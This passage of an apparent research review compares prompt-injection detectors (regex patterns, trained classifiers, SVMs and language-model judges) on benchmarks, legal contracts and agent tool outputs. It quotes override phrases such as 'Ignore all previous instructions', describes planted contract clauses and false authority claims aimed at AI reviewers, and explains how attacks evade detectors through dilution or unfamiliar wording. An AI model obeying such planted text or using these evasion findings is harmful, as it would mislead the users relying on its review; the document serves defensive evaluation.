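The full hybrid had higher recall and precision than the encoder alone on both outside sets, so it did not simply flag more texts. The last result in the first row is doubtful. The other results on that set imply that 38.5% of its texts are attacks. With that share, the hybrid's recall and precision would give an accuracy of 98.7%, but Ji and colleagues report 97.9%.

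The two counting rules raised recall more than the eight word lists did on every set, possibly because an encoder already detects the listed words and their synonyms but is worse at counting. Ji and colleagues did not test the hybrid on NotInject, where the word lists would presumably match many of the harmless prompts. They did prepare for such matches by generating harmless examples of each attack pattern for the training data.

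Rules can also use information that isn't in the text being checked. Hashmi and colleagues compare each email with what the user asked for. If the user wants a summary and the email tells the agent to send a message, the mismatch is a clue that a filter reading only the email can't detect. Adding such checks to their hybrid raised its mean F1 over five test sets from 0.35 to 0.41. That is still low, but the best of five ready-made detectors reached only 0.22.

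CASCADE is a filter for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Its developers tested a hand-set score on its own. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe 93 regular expressions and 50 signal terms that produce a risk score from 0 to 100. Words such as "debug" and "explain" suppress weak signals. The filter flags a text if the score exceeds 50 or if the rules recognise a type of injection. On a set of 5,000 texts, it caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless texts. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 1% of flagged inputs would be attacks.

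CASCADE's full version uses a different and much more sensitive set of rules. These alone had 84% recall but flagged 53% of harmless texts. The later stages use an encoder to compare each text with 565 reference texts, then combine the similarity with the rules' results. They cut the false positive rate to 12% and raised recall to 95%. The rules can be noisy because the encoder removes most of their false alarms.

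Those percentages count as flagged every text that the system sent to a person for review, which was 68.5% of all texts. The developers had also used the same 5,000 texts to tune the system. About two-thirds of the texts are inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call, and whether the text is an attack is clear from the wrapper alone. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without a wrapper. Without it, recall fell from 98% to 86% and the FPR rose from 3% to 21%.

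## Hand-written patterns against detectors trained for the same test

Two studies from 2026 tested hand-written patterns alongside trained models, and in both the patterns missed most of the attacks. On the ordinary test set of PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's any-match list caught 3.5% of attacks with no false positives. A DeBERTa encoder they fine-tuned for the benchmark caught about 99%, with a false positive rate of 1.2% and an F1 of 0.988. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, J Alex Corll reports that 75 patterns caught 14.1% of attacks with 99.2% precision. A linear model Corll trained on 5,000 examples caught 96.0%, and the 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 44.4%.

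The patterns would probably have lost any fair contest on recall, but both tests favoured the models trained for them.

### Where the test prompts came from

PIDS-Bench has a main set of 35,000 prompts, from which Shire and Kim set aside 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. About half the attacks come from three public collections, and nine-tenths of those come from just one of the three. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, produced the other attacks by paraphrasing existing ones, and it also rewrote every harmless prompt.

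Shire and Kim kept all the paraphrases of one original together, so no model trained on a variant of a test prompt. But the training and test prompts still came from the same collections and the same paraphraser, and a model can learn the style of both. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on the test prompts derived from templates and 0.983 on the others. The word regression's strongest signs of an attack include "and", "the" and "you". Those words can't reveal an attack, so the regression had probably picked up a difference in length or style between the collections.

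Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much classifiers benefit when test prompts come from a familiar source. The study covers 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including two of the three attack collections in PIDS-Bench. Its classifiers read an LLM's activations, the numbers the LLM computes while it processes a prompt. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so cues to the source were easy to find. A text encoder's AUROC might fall by a different amount, but the encoder has access to many of the same cues.

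The PIDS-Bench patterns were also unusually narrow. Shire and Kim sorted the attacks into types with a separate set of hand-written rules, which classed 29% as explicit instructions to disregard earlier directions. The detection list had patterns for such instructions too, yet it caught only 3.5% of all attacks. Shire and Kim wrote the list before the test, never adjusted it, and present it as a lower bound. A broader list would surely catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

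*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests filters on documents that a program retrieves to help a model answer a question. Its hand-written patterns caught 68.8% of attacks and flagged 12.9% of harmless texts. A small language model fine-tuned for the task caught 99.4% and flagged 2.6%. Protect AI's detector, which was not tuned for this task, also beat the patterns on both measures, catching 88.8% and flagging 7.0%. The first Prompt Guard caught 90.0% of attacks but flagged 69.0% of harmless texts, far more than the patterns did.

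Corll's test set has 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Corll set them aside before training and confirmed that none appeared in the training data by comparing content hashes, which are short codes computed from each text. The check was needed because 18.6% of the prompts in an earlier test set had also been in its training set. But the test set covers the same attack types and languages as the training data, which Corll did not use to train Prompt Guard 2. The 96.0% therefore comes from a model fitted to Corll's definition of an attack, and the 44.4% from one fitted to Meta's.

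The published result for the 75 patterns can't come from these 524 prompts. On this set, a recall of 14.1% would mean the patterns caught 35 attacks. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one, so the published precision of 99.2% isn't possible. The figures probably come from a larger set, which makes the comparison with the linear model approximate, but this is unlikely to explain an 82-point gap in recall.

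### Harmless prompts about security

PIDS-Bench also contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from public collections of conversations and instructions, filtering for topics such as security and system prompts. They wrote the other 600, in categories such as security education, attack analysis and fiction.

The table compares the filters on these prompts and on the ordinary test set. Shire and Kim report every F1 score but leave out some recall and FPR values, so the figures marked "about" are calculated from F1 and the other published rates.

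| Filter | Trained on PIDS-Bench | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Security-related harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-match patterns | No | 3.5% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Word regression | Yes | about 98% | 5.1% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | Yes | about 99% | 2.5% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | about 99% | 1.2% | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI, second version | No | 85.8% | about 5% | 21.6% |
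| DeBERTa-PI | No | 94.4% | about 45% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | No | 36.9% | about 0% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | No | 42.0% | about 6% | 18.0% |

The patterns flagged 22.9% of the security-related prompts, while the three models trained on the benchmark flagged 38% to 47%, but the patterns' lower rate is not an advantage when the filters are compared at the same recall. If the DeBERTa filter kept only a random one in 28 of its alarms, it would catch 3.5% of attacks, like the patterns, but flag only 1.4% of the security-related prompts. It would also raise, on average, less than one false alarm on the 1,848 ordinary harmless prompts, so the patterns' perfect precision is no evidence of an advantage either.

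Prompt Guard 2 was not trained on the benchmark, yet it caught ten times as many attacks as the patterns. It raised practically no false alarms on ordinary prompts and fewer than the patterns on security-related ones. ProtectAI and Llama Guard also caught more attacks than the patterns and raised fewer false alarms on security-related prompts.

The patterns were 6.5 times as likely to flag a harmless security-related prompt as they were to flag an attack. If most of an agent's harmless input were of this kind, an alarm would lower the probability that the flagged input was an attack. People who write about prompt injection quote its stock phrases, while most attacks in the test set apparently use other words.

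The trained models' false alarms are still a serious problem. Shire and Kim trained each model five times and never found a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts from public collections. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest share of these prompts flagged averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Small adjustments to the threshold make little difference, because DeBERTa assigns high attack probabilities to prompts it wrongly flags. In one run, it gave 32.1% of all the security-related prompts a probability of 0.9 or higher.

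An operator who accepts a lower recall has more options. With an adjusted threshold, DistilBERT could keep its false alarms on the security-related prompts to 5% with a recall of 78.9%, although Shire and Kim needed the correct labels to find that threshold. The ProtectAI detector, at its default threshold, flagged 8.3% of the prompts from public collections and had an F1 of 0.904.

More training data solved only part of the problem. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language and retrained the encoders. DeBERTa's false alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 from public collections. The new training prompts were much more like the 600 than the public ones. Adding 100, 200 or 300 of them instead of 419 made no consistent difference to false alarms on the public prompts.

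This makes some of the improvements on NotInject less impressive. Hashmi and colleagues nearly eliminated false alarms on that set by training on prompts from it, but their model may have learned its style more than the difference between harmless prompts and attacks.

### What trained detectors learn instead of intent

Training favours any feature that separates the two labels in the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with intent. Suppose that words such as "disregard" appear in 30% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless training prompts. If such words are independent of the other features, the right weight is ln(30/0.5), or about 4.1. In the 872 harmless prompts from public collections, they appear in 22.7%. If the rate in attacks stayed at 30%, the right weight would now be ln(30/22.7), or about 0.3. The weight of 4.1 suited the training data, but in the new setting it ranks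 many harmless prompts above attacks that don't use such words, and moving the threshold can't correct the ranking.

The word regression in PIDS-Bench shows this directly, because its weights are readable. "Tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" are among its strongest signs of attack. It assigned a 72% probability of attack to a user's question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool, and 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Nobody can read an encoder's weights this way, so Shire and Kim offer the same explanation for DeBERTa only as a hypothesis.

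*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes three regularities of this kind in the data developers use to train defences. Attacks often contain trigger words that are rare in harmless examples. Planted instructions tend to come at the end of the text. Security-related tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, are more common in attacks than in harmless examples.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested how much trigger words affect existing detectors. They ran each detector on the 113 harmless NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words each, counted how many it flagged, then removed the trigger words and tested again. For comparison, they also ran the detectors on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts.

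| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | With three trigger words | With those words removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI, second version | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the better test, since the ordinary prompts differ from the others in more than their trigger words. Removing the words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's. It eliminated a much smaller share of Lakera Guard's and almost none of those from the deepset detector, which already flagged two-thirds of ordinary prompts. Something other than the listed words must explain most of these last two detectors' refusals, although Li and colleagues conclude that surface wording drives the refusals. Deleting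 three words can also garble a sentence, so a good control would be to add or remove neutral technical words of the same length. Li and colleagues say such words had no comparable effect, but give no figures.

They studied the effect of position on LLMs fine-tuned to resist injection, rather than on filters. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could find no answer. A Mistral model trained with a defence called SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. With another defence, StruQ, the rates were 2.4% and 62.2%. A Llama 3 model with StruQ refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second, but this result is harder to interpret because the prompt put the second question in a separate data field. StruQ trains models to give instructions in that field less authority, so ignoring the question may have been what the training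 intended. The Mistral prompt did not separate the questions this way.

Filters are also sensitive to format. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless security-related prompts in JSON, which many tools use for their output, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them. A prefix that looked like a system prompt raised this to 92%.

Error rates also varied with subject matter, and the pattern differed between models. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary but raised few false alarms. The word-based regression caught 91.6% of those attacks but flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts.

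### Simple features with fitted weights

Corll's linear model lies between a pattern list and an encoder. It is an SVM that checks for up to 15,000 sequences of three to five characters within words, each with its own fitted weight. A person can inspect those weights. Checking an input takes less than a millisecond, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 on the same machine.

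Human judgement goes into designing the training data instead of setting the points. Corll divided the data into 32 cells, one for each combination of eight attack types and four languages, and filled 31 of them. Each filled cell contains attacks and harmless texts that are similar in language, format, topic and length, so the model can't easily separate them by those features. A typical English cell has 433 texts, but a typical Arabic one has only 41.

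On an earlier version of the data, Corll tested the effect of matching by mixing matched and unmatched training examples. The average F1 over three runs was 0.837 with only matched examples and 0.788 with none. Models trained on poorly structured data tended to rely on fragments of words such as "secret" and "password". Even without matched examples, the model's F1 was far above the 0.247 that Corll reports for the patterns. The test sets differ, but this suggests that most of the linear model's lead over the patterns comes from fitting weights to thousands of features.

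The SVM's lead over Prompt Guard 2 is harder to judge because their false positive rates differed. The SVM flagged 31 of the 276 harmless prompts (11.2%), and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14 (5.1%). If the SVM dropped 17 in every 31 of its alarms at random, its false positive rate would match Prompt Guard 2's and its recall would be 43.3%, close to Prompt Guard 2's 44.4%. Raising the SVM's threshold should preserve more recall than dropping alarms at random, so the SVM is probably ahead at equal false positive rates, but Corll's figures don't show by how much.

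Even with careful matching, the SVM couldn't reliably distinguish an attack from a quotation of one. On 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks, it flagged 51.9%, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. A higher threshold reduced the SVM's false-positive rate to 12.3%, but Corll doesn't give its recall at that threshold. An attack and an exact quotation of it contain the same character sequences, so the SVM can separate them only by the text around them.

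PromptScreen (Rao et al., 2025) is built around a similar linear SVM. It normalises the text and then uses TF-IDF features, which give more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. Its developers used more than 30,000 prompts. Corll sees the main difference as PromptScreen's developers concentrating on the model and the surrounding pipeline, while Corll concentrates on the data.

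*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of model more widely, on jailbreaks from nine public sources. When the training and test data both included all nine sources, an SVM on words and word pairs had an F1 of 0.964 and a fine-tuned DeBERTa had 0.963. The SVM took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on a CPU, and DeBERTa took 27.5 milliseconds on a GPU.

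When Majhi and colleagues trained on four sources and tested on the other five, the SVM's recall fell to 27.0% and DeBERTa's to 47.9%. The published precision implies that the SVM flagged about 7 of the 100 harmless prompts and DeBERTa about 19, so part of DeBERTa's higher recall came from flagging more prompts overall. Several of the held-out sources also consist largely of direct harmful requests, which contain none of the tricks typical of jailbreaks. Even so, the SVM's fitted weights helped little against attacks with unfamiliar vocabulary, and most of its misses were high-confidence errors.

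Majhi and colleagues also put hand-written patterns in front of a trained model, so that the patterns could decide a case before the model saw it. The model, a set of gradient-boosted trees on TF-IDF features, had an F1 of 0.968 by itself and 0.909 with the patterns in front. If the patterns caused the whole drop, they added roughly 400 errors on the 1,050 or so prompts they decided. On a version of the test with altered spelling, the patterns decided far fewer prompts and F1 fell only from 0.948 to 0.942, which supports the view that the patterns caused the drop. F1 might have fallen less if the patterns had been inputs to the trees, as in Ji and colleagues' hybrid.

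## Five patterns against eleven detectors on legal contracts

Hand-written patterns do better relative to trained detectors when the text is unlike the detectors' training data. Legal contracts are the clearest published example. A company's lawyers may ask a language model questions about the other party's draft, such as whether the supplier guarantees a level of service. The other party can write an instruction into the draft to try to make the model miss something. Heimann and colleagues planted such instructions in real contracts and compared five regular expressions with eleven ready-made detectors.

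The comparison used 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The median contract in each set has about 6,400 tokens, or 13 chunks for a detector that reads 512 at a time. One flagged chunk flags the whole contract, so to keep false alarms to 1% of harmless contracts of this length, a detector can flag only about one harmless chunk in 1,300, assuming errors are independent.

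The recall test inserted nine different attacks, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each set, giving 540 attacked contracts per set. Each attack is an instruction to the reviewing model to report something false, report nothing, or rely on one clause alone. Four resemble attacks on chatbots, with override phrases or forged system messages. The other five look like contract clauses or drafting notes.

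The five patterns cover phrases that tell a reader to ignore, disregard, forget, override or not follow earlier instructions. Heimann and colleagues wrote them from published examples of prompt injection before they scored any contract.

| Filter | Clean contracts flagged (private / public) | Attacks caught at 1% FPR (private / public) | Attacks caught at default threshold, second question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
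| Five patterns | 0.29% / 0.00% | 22.2% / 22.2%, at the FPRs on the left | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% / 0.20% | 21.3% / 23.9% | 21.5% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% / 11.76% | 38.0% / 31.5% | 71.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% / 11.96% | 4.6% / 31.3% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 60.61% / 42.55% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 21.2% |

The first column of figures uses the detectors' default threshold of 0.5. The last column comes from a repeat of the test in which the attacks targeted a question about confidentiality instead of service levels. It apparently counts only contracts that the detector hadn't flagged before the attack was inserted. The patterns' figure in that column follows from their wording, which doesn't depend on the question.

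### What "not dominated" means

One filter Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both recall and false positive rate, and better on at least one of them. No trained detector dominated the five patterns, because every detector that caught more attacks also flagged more clean contracts.

This claim is much weaker than saying the patterns were better. A filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate (FPR) of zero, so another filter can dominate it only by catching attacks with no false positives. The 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 is nearly such a filter. It flagged no clean contracts and caught at most 0.4% of attacks at a 1% FPR, and no other trained detector dominates it either.

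When neither of two filters is better on both missed attacks and false alarms, the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 10 of 1,000 private contracts contain an attack. The patterns would catch about two of the ten and raise three false alarms. At its default threshold, the Horizon Labs detector would catch about seven and raise 152 false alarms. That is about 30 more false alarms for each additional attack caught. This may be acceptable if a lawyer reads every contract anyway, but not if the software rejects whatever the filter flags.

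The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 came closest to the patterns, with practically the same recall. Across both sets, it flagged 8 of the 1,193 clean contracts and the patterns flagged 2, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns, which take five lines of code, seem to have performed about as well as this detector.

Horizon Labs, at a 1% FPR, had higher recall than the patterns on both sets of contracts, and so did PIGuard and the first and second Prompt Guard on the public set. These comparisons slightly favor the detectors, because the patterns' FPR was below 1%. A matched comparison would raise each detector's threshold until it flagged 0.29% of the private contracts, but Heimann and colleagues don't report recall at that setting.

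The patterns' 22.2% recall also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. In every contract, the patterns catch the two attacks that contain "Ignore all previous instructions" and miss the other seven. If one of those two had been left out, recall would have been one in eight, or 12.5%. The two attacks and the five patterns also draw on the same published vocabulary, so catching them is weak evidence that the patterns would catch a real attacker.

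A lawyer who wanted to mislead the model probably wouldn't use that phrase, because people on the other side may read the contract too. One missed attack looks like an ordinary clause and requires any AI system reviewing the agreement to record that there are no service-level commitments. A sixth pattern for "system reviewing this Agreement" would catch it, but would also match a harmless request in the same study for AI reviewers to include the agreement's effective date.

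### Wording and function

Heimann and colleagues then tested what the trained detectors respond to, using 504 sentences that vary wording and function separately. Each sentence combines:

- one of six functions, five of them harmful and the sixth the harmless request for the effective date
- one of two addressees, "you" or an AI system
- "must" or "shall"
- one of three openings: none, "Ignore all previous instructions", or "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof"
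- one of seven contract topics.

The override phrase raised the average score of Prompt Guard 2 (86M) from 0.04 to 0.94. Whether a sentence was harmful made almost no difference, since the model flagged harmful sentences 0.5 percentage points less often than harmless ones. Horizon Labs also flagged harmful sentences less often, by 4.3 points. Wolf Defender did best of the eleven on this measure, flagging harmful sentences 27.9 points more often than harmless ones. According to Meta's *prompt guard* page, the company trained Prompt Guard 2 on a large corpus of known attacks, which probably explains why stock phrases affect its scores so strongly.

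The five patterns can't distinguish what a sentence does from how it is worded either. They would flag the sentences that begin with the override phrase, which are a third of each group (140 of the 420 harmful sentences and 28 of the 84 harmless ones).

The phrase "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised the second ProtectAI detector's average score by 0.463, almost as much as the override phrase did (0.464). Lawyers often use "notwithstanding" this way, which probably explains some of the clean contracts the detector flagged. The phrase barely changed the first version's scores, and that version flagged only 0.59% of private contracts and 2.35% of public ones.

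Naming an AI system as the addressee should make a sentence in a contract more suspicious. It lowered Wolf Defender's average score by 0.26, raised Horizon Labs's by 0.16, and made little difference for several other detectors.

In sentences without the override phrase, most of the detectors that responded at all reacted mainly to one function, telling the model to leave out a finding. The first ProtectAI detector flagged 29 of 280 harmful sentences, and 28 of those had this function. To test whether the detectors were responding to the function or just the phrasing, Heimann and colleagues had another language model, GPT-6 Astra Light, write new attacks on four other review questions. It had no access to the original attacks and could not use words such as "ignore" and "disregard". PIGuard and the first ProtectAI detector did much worse on the new attacks, so those two had been responding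 to particular phrasing. The other detectors did about as well as before. The five patterns would presumably have caught almost none of the new attacks, because they look for the forbidden words.

### Attacks inside long documents

An encoder gives each chunk a single score, so a short attack can go undetected among hundreds of harmless tokens. Heimann and colleagues measured this dilution by scoring each attack alone and then inside contracts the detector hadn't flagged before.

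| Detector | Chat-style attacks flagged alone | The same attacks flagged in contracts | Contract-style attacks flagged alone | The same attacks flagged in contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 2 of 5 | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 | – |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 | 5% |
| ProtectAI, first version | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 | – |

The five patterns have an advantage in long contracts because a regular expression matches a phrase equally well in a sentence and in a 300-page agreement. But this advantage is limited to phrases on the list. It wouldn't help with the contract-style attacks, most of which the detectors missed even without any surrounding text.

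Horizon Labs's 54% overstates how well it detects attacks, because it also flagged 38% of the same contracts when the inserted text was harmless. The same problem appears in its results on the study's other measure, paired AUC, which is the proportion of contracts in which the attacked version scores higher than the original, with ties counting as half. Horizon Labs had the highest paired AUC of the eleven detectors on the private contracts, 0.898, but it still reached 0.833 when the inserted text was harmless.

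Half of those harmless insertions were the request for the effective date, which resembles an attack, and half were a routine clause about sending notices. Even if the request always raised the score, an average of 0.833 would imply a paired AUC of about 0.67 for the notices clause. Horizon Labs' score therefore depends partly on the edit itself, possibly because any insertion moves the text after it into different chunks. The same detector ranked first in Liu's tests on agent tool outputs, where PIGuard and the second ProtectAI detector did badly.

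For some detectors, the score depends almost entirely on the original contract. Heimann and colleagues inserted each of 14 texts, including harmless ones, into each of the 60 contracts. For the second ProtectAI detector, the contract explained 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, depending on the set, and the inserted text explained less than 1%. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M), the inserted text explained about 80% or more.

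Lowering the threshold may not recover the missed attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested the second ProtectAI detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on several kinds of attack, including instructions at the end of emails and tables. The missed attacks scored 0.01 or less on average. Biswas's explanation is that harmful-sounding content raises the scores far more reliably than a planted instruction does. A politely worded instruction in an ordinary document can therefore score about the same as the document without it.

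Scoring a text in smaller pieces reduces dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested its 15-word windows on emails from 20 to 2,000 words long. The AUROC was at least 0.9978 at every length, so attacked emails nearly always scored higher than harmless ones. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged every harmless text of 2,000 words. A new window starts every five words, so a text of that length has 398 windows, and each can cause a false alarm.

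Raising the threshold for longer texts helps, but a threshold that caught every attack at 2,000 words still flagged 29.6% of the harmless texts. The median contract is longer than 4,000 words.

### False claims without instructions

Three other texts in the contract study contain no instruction. One says that lawyers for both parties have reviewed the service-level provisions and confirmed that the agreement makes no such commitments. Another says that the lawyers have completed their review and no questions remain. The third says that the terms are in a separate side letter and are excluded from review. If these statements are false, a model that treats them as true may stop looking for the clause that contradicts them.

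The five patterns can't match these claims, and the trained detectors did no better. Apart from the few detectors that flag almost any contract text, only the first Prompt Guard flagged one of the three claims when the claim was scored alone. It flagged 2% of the contracts containing that claim, the same rate as for harmless insertions. Heimann and colleagues consider such claims outside what the detectors' makers set out to catch. That is fair to the makers, but a buyer still needs some protection against these claims.

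*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a similar failure on 8,400 emails. The emails come in pairs that differ in one clause, which asserts authority in one version and makes a neutral request in the other. The first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 at telling them apart and the second had 0.59, both close to guessing.

Neither study shows that a bare claim would change a model's answer. Heimann and colleagues measured detection, not whether a reviewing model would be misled. *LongPIBench* tested attacks on models with long documents, including one type that pretends to come from an authority, such as the organisers of a conference. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this attack succeeded 70% of the time in email summaries and 87% in code review. An attack that combined the usual tricks, including an override phrase, succeeded 25% and 33% of the time, respectively.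 The authority attack also told the model what to do, so the result is evidence that claiming authority works, but not that a claim works without an instruction.

A better pattern list or more training data can solve only part of this problem, because a sentence saying that a lawyer approved a clause or put terms in a side letter may be true in one contract and false in another. For false statements, Heimann and colleagues recommend checking each of the model's answers against the text it cites.

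### Language models as judges

Prompted language models beat both the patterns and the trained detectors. Heimann and colleagues gave two Anthropic models a two-part definition of manipulation, based on whom an instruction addresses and what effect it has. They then asked the models whether each chunk contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Neither model was further trained for the task.

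The larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a paired AUC of 1.000 on both sets of contracts and raised no false alarms. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.982 on the private contracts and 0.969 on the public ones. On the 504 sentences, Opus flagged the harmful functions 97.9 percentage points more often than the harmless one, compared with 27.9 points for the best trained detector.

Opus's zero false alarms may come from fewer contracts than the patterns' results. Haiku's published false positive rates, 1.67% and 5.00%, match 1 in 60 and 3 in 60, so they apparently cover only the contracts used for the attacks. If the same is true of Opus, it raised no false alarms on 120 contracts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The patterns' 2 false alarms in 1,193 contracts are stronger evidence of a low rate, but Opus detects so many more attacks that this doesn't change the overall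 result.

Running Opus on everything is expensive, so Heimann and colleagues also tested a cascade in which Haiku reads every chunk and Opus checks only the ones Haiku flags. The cascade cost 6.5 times less than Opus alone and 0.02 cents per contract more than Haiku alone. It caught 90.0% of the attacks in the private contracts with no false alarms. Haiku had flagged 80% of the contracts containing the harmless request for an effective date, and Opus rejected all of those flags.

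A cascade can't catch an attack that the first model misses, so its recall is never higher than Haiku's. The cost figures come from clean contracts, where Haiku rarely escalates to Opus, so a contract full of suspicious passages would cost more to check. Nobody measured how long the checks take, which could matter to a lawyer waiting for an answer.

Both models detected some of the false claims that contain no instruction. Haiku detected more of them than Opus, probably because Opus applied the written definition more strictly. If so, a broader definition might catch more of these claims, but it might also flag true statements about legal review.

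All three researchers work at Ivo, which sells AI contract review to in-house legal teams and so has an interest in showing that language models can do this job safely. Outsiders can't check the private contracts, but the main results also hold on the public ones, and the researchers have released their attacks and prompts. The same team wrote the original attacks, the definition of manipulation and the five patterns, so the definition may suit these attacks especially well.

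### Ten written rules for a language model

People can also write a longer list of rules and have a language model apply them. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with ten rules for what counts as prompt injection, including taking control away from the original task, asking for secrets, requesting extra work and posing as a system message. Additional rules for agents describe what is harmless, such as instructions from a source the user named.

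AgentWatcher checks an agent's next action in two steps. First, it uses a model's attention weights to select up to three passages of about 210 tokens each. These weights indicate how strongly each token influenced the action. Then a second, small language model receives the passages, the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a short explanation, gives a verdict and quotes any instruction it found.

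In AgentWatcher, a trained model decides whether each rule matches and how much the match counts. The rules have no preset point values, so good results for AgentWatcher are evidence for explicit rules but not for hand-set weights.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence on AgentDojo and on GovReport, a set of long government reports.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded on GovReport |
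| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 22% | 86% |
| Prompt Guard | 40% | 13% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6% | 80% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 1% | 6% |

The trained detectors did little to stop attacks on the long reports. AgentWatcher's success there doesn't depend much on selecting passages, because attacks still succeeded only 6% of the time when the monitor read the entire text. Selection mattered more on a set of programming files, where it reduced the attack success rate from 10% to 3%.

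Wang and colleagues also compared their own rules with three sets of ten that GPT-4o-mini generated. The model wrote the first set directly, derived the second by summarising 100 training examples, and split the third evenly between rules about what is an injection and rules about what isn't. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with every set. The second set was slightly better at stopping attacks on several of the long-text datasets, but the agent completed 65% of AgentDojo tasks with it, compared with 71% with either the third set or the human-written rules.

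Some of the generated rules are very vague. One treats excessive or irrelevant detail as a sign of injection if it serves to distract the model, which nobody could turn into a useful regular expression. Such rules worked nearly as well as careful ones, which suggests that the monitor relies mostly on its own knowledge of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues had also fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples, half of them with attacks. With the human-written rules, it did almost as well before this training, but they did not compare the rule sets on the untuned model or test it without rules. It is therefore unclear how much the rules contribute.

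Each check takes about 8 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so Wang and colleagues suggest running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as payments or shell commands. AgentWatcher also raises false alarms when a legitimate request looks like an attack. In one test, the user wanted a set of pencils, and the agent found an email from someone called Alice asking for a new light bulb. Alice gave her account name and password and said to pay through her account. AgentWatcher flagged the email under three of its rules. No one could tell from the text alone whether the agent should trust Alice.

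## Trained detectors on agent tool outputs

Much of what an agent reads is short, structured text returned by software, such as a list of transactions or a calendar entry. One of AgentDojo's simulated tools confirms a password change with a field called "message" and the words "Password updated." The detector PIGuard gives this output an attack score of 1.00, the maximum. Liu tested fifteen ready-made detectors on such outputs and found that their results on a standard injection benchmark poorly predicted how well they would work in an agent.

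### Replaying an agent's tool calls

AgentDojo simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel booking service. It has 97 user tasks, each with a list of tool calls that completes it. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the 339 outputs. The environment contained no attacks, so the outputs are certain to be harmless.

Liu then put an attack in every place where AgentDojo lets an outsider write, such as the description of a calendar event, and reran the same calls. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. An earlier attempt to search the outputs for the exact text of the attack missed every output that carried one of the main attacks. AgentDojo returns its data in YAML format, which breaks long text into separate lines, so the exact text no longer appeared.

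The second test, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu added them to product names in the catalogue, which an outside seller could write. The 62 attacks came from another collection, InjecAgent, and produced 584 injected outputs.

The third test, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions, which a model then has to use for a task. It is not based on agents. Liu used 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 that contained attacks.

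The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The "caught" columns use the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test, and the other columns use the default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

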